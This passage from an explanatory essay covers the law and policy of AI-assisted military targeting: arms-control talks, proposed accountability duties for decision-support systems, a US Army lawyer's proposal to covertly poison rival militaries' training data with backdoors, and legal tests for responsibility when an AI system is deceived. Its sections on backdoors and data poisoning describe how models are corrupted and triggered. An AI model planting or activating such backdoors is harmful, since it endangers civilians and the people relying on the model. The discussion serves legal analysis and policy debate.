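Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons and decision support separately. Since 2016 a group of government experts has met to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particularly harmful arms. Just Security reports that the group was still discussing draft text in 2025. Decision support has no comparable process. It falls under the broader topic of AI in the military domain. UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on that topic in Geneva in June 2026.

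The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in 2023, is the closest counterpart to the Pentagon's directive. It is broader, covering military AI as well as autonomous weapons. But it is a political commitment without legal force, whereas Pentagon officials have to follow the directive. Human Rights Watch complains that the declaration and similar texts rely on abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure duties that states already have. It wants governments to agree on good practice for testing, legal reviews, audits and reviews after military action.

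### The dispute over new duties

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the military would preserve logs and reasoning traces. Naming a person would take almost no effort, but careful review at every stage would be impossible at 86 seconds per target, so a force would need many more reviewers or would have to strike fewer targets.

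Their proposal also includes a mandatory legal review of each system as a "means or method of warfare". Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method would be unlawful, but a program that recommends targets does not obviously fit those terms. A review could be useful even if the lawyers approved nearly everything, because someone would have to produce test results for them. However, it would cover only the version they examined.

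An incident repository would interfere less with operations, but it would miss any fault that nobody noticed, including most successful backdoors and many wrong identifications. Its coverage would also depend on what counted as an incident. A repository limited to software failures would have excluded the analyst's 2019 note about Minab, which described a bad record.

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, want a moratorium on AI-based targeting decisions until governments have ensured meaningful human control, suitable data, and predictable, traceable systems. The moratorium would prevent errors that start in the software, but would leave the old databases in use. It might still permit tools that only look for reasons not to strike, since decisions to attack aren't based on them.

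Opponents of new duties argue that the law already binds commanders whatever tools they use. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while competitors went ahead. On this view, a clear chain of command protects civilians better than another layer of approval, and delay also does harm if the software would have caught errors.

This argument is persuasive about who should answer for a strike, but weaker on how to establish what went wrong. Investigators can't hold a commander to account without knowing what the system displayed and what its testers had found. Even the memorandum requires testing, so the two sides are closer on that than their language suggests. They differ more over who sees the results and whether a poor result can keep a system out of use.

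### Poisoning an enemy's systems

Some military lawyers see data poisoning as an opportunity. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the United States covertly corrupt the training data of rivals such as China and Russia, which might cause their drones to misidentify American vehicles. Conti would use Title 50 of the US Code, which allows covert action if the president approves it in a formal finding and Congress is notified. Recruiting an insider, such as an engineer on the rival's AI project, would be the most effective method but also the riskiest.

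Conti accepts that the law of war does not bind such operations in peacetime, but would have planners follow its principles as policy. They would choose military systems as targets and design backdoors to activate only in clearly military situations. It may be difficult to limit activation this precisely, because a backdoor trained on Joe Biden's name also responded to other presidents.

The proposal has other risks, several of which Conti acknowledges. The United States is especially exposed to retaliation because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. An enemy might also keep using a corrupted system that still destroyed things, and blame the United States when it killed civilians. Conti thinks reducing the enemy's confidence and accuracy is worth these risks. But if the enemy cares little about civilians, making its targeting less accurate could lead to more civilian deaths.

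Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the law of war leaves a gap because it applies once an armed conflict exists, while data poisoning mostly takes place years earlier. Harm that appears later does not bring the original act under that law. White also doubts that poisoning is just a modern form of sabotage. Contaminated fuel affects the vehicles that burn it, but civilian and military developers share and reuse data, so the corruption can spread to hospitals or relief work and may be impossible to remove.

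White suggests starting with the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of basic humanitarian principles in cases that no treaty covers. A state planning to poison data would have to ask whether harm to civilians was foreseeable, whether essential services relied on the data, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. White admits that most lawyers think the clause also applies only in armed conflict, and it would not supply detailed rules. For now it is an argument for restraint that a government could easily reject.

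### Who is responsible when a deceived system hits civilians

Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. If a decoy draws a missile onto a house, the side that fired it is normally still the attacker and had the duty to take precautions. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, proposes that this duty should pass to the side that deceived an AI system if it can foresee that the trick will cause death, injury or damage, because the trick is then itself an attack. The deceiver would then have to verify what the system will hit, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and reduce that harm where feasible.

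| What the enemy does | Who has the attacker's duties under Kwik's test |
|---|---|
| Triggers a backdoor so that a system strikes civilians or its owner's troops | The enemy |
| Makes a system see tanks that aren't there, so that it wastes shots near civilians | The enemy, if the harm was foreseeable |
| Poisons training data months earlier to make a model less accurate | Usually the force using the system |
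| Hides its own soldiers from the system | Usually the force using the system |

The Oslo Manual, an expert restatement of the law published in 2020, would shift responsibility to someone who interferes with a weapon intending it to strike indiscriminately, but not to someone who merely foresees this. Kwik would shift it in both cases, because even a careful user often can't detect the manipulation in time. The second case has a precedent in the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to divert the bombs from military targets and did not want the houses destroyed.

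The test covers backdoors better than ordinary poisoning. Someone who activates a backdoor chooses the moment and can often see who is nearby. But a state that corrupts a data set in peacetime may not know where, when or even whether the enemy will use the model, so the harm may be too remote to count as foreseeable. That state could avoid an attacker's duties both because the law of war did not apply when it acted and because the harm was too uncertain. Activating a backdoor during a war, however, is a new act under the law of war.

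Even when the enemy counts as the attacker, the force using the system must monitor it, make it reasonably resistant to manipulation and intervene if civilians are in danger. Kwik limits these duties to manipulation that the force could foresee and identify. A command that skipped basic checks on a model of unknown origin would therefore have a weaker excuse than one that had scanned the model and found nothing.

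Having a human decision-maker also affects how the rule against perfidy applies. The rule forbids fighters to harm an enemy by pretending to have protected status, for example as civilians. Kwik doubts that it is perfidy to use a pattern that makes an autonomous weapon label soldiers as civilians, because the weapon is only running its program. Decision-support systems, however, always have a human decision-maker. If the same label persuades that person to cancel a strike, the case for perfidy is stronger because a human has been deceived.

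Applying the test requires evidence of what the enemy knew. Kwik suggests inferring this from the method of attack, since a backdoor that makes a system strike a particular kind of target is unlikely to be an accident. The force that used the system is probably the only party able to examine it. If that force kept no record of the model version, the input and the output, it may be unable to show that anyone deceived it.
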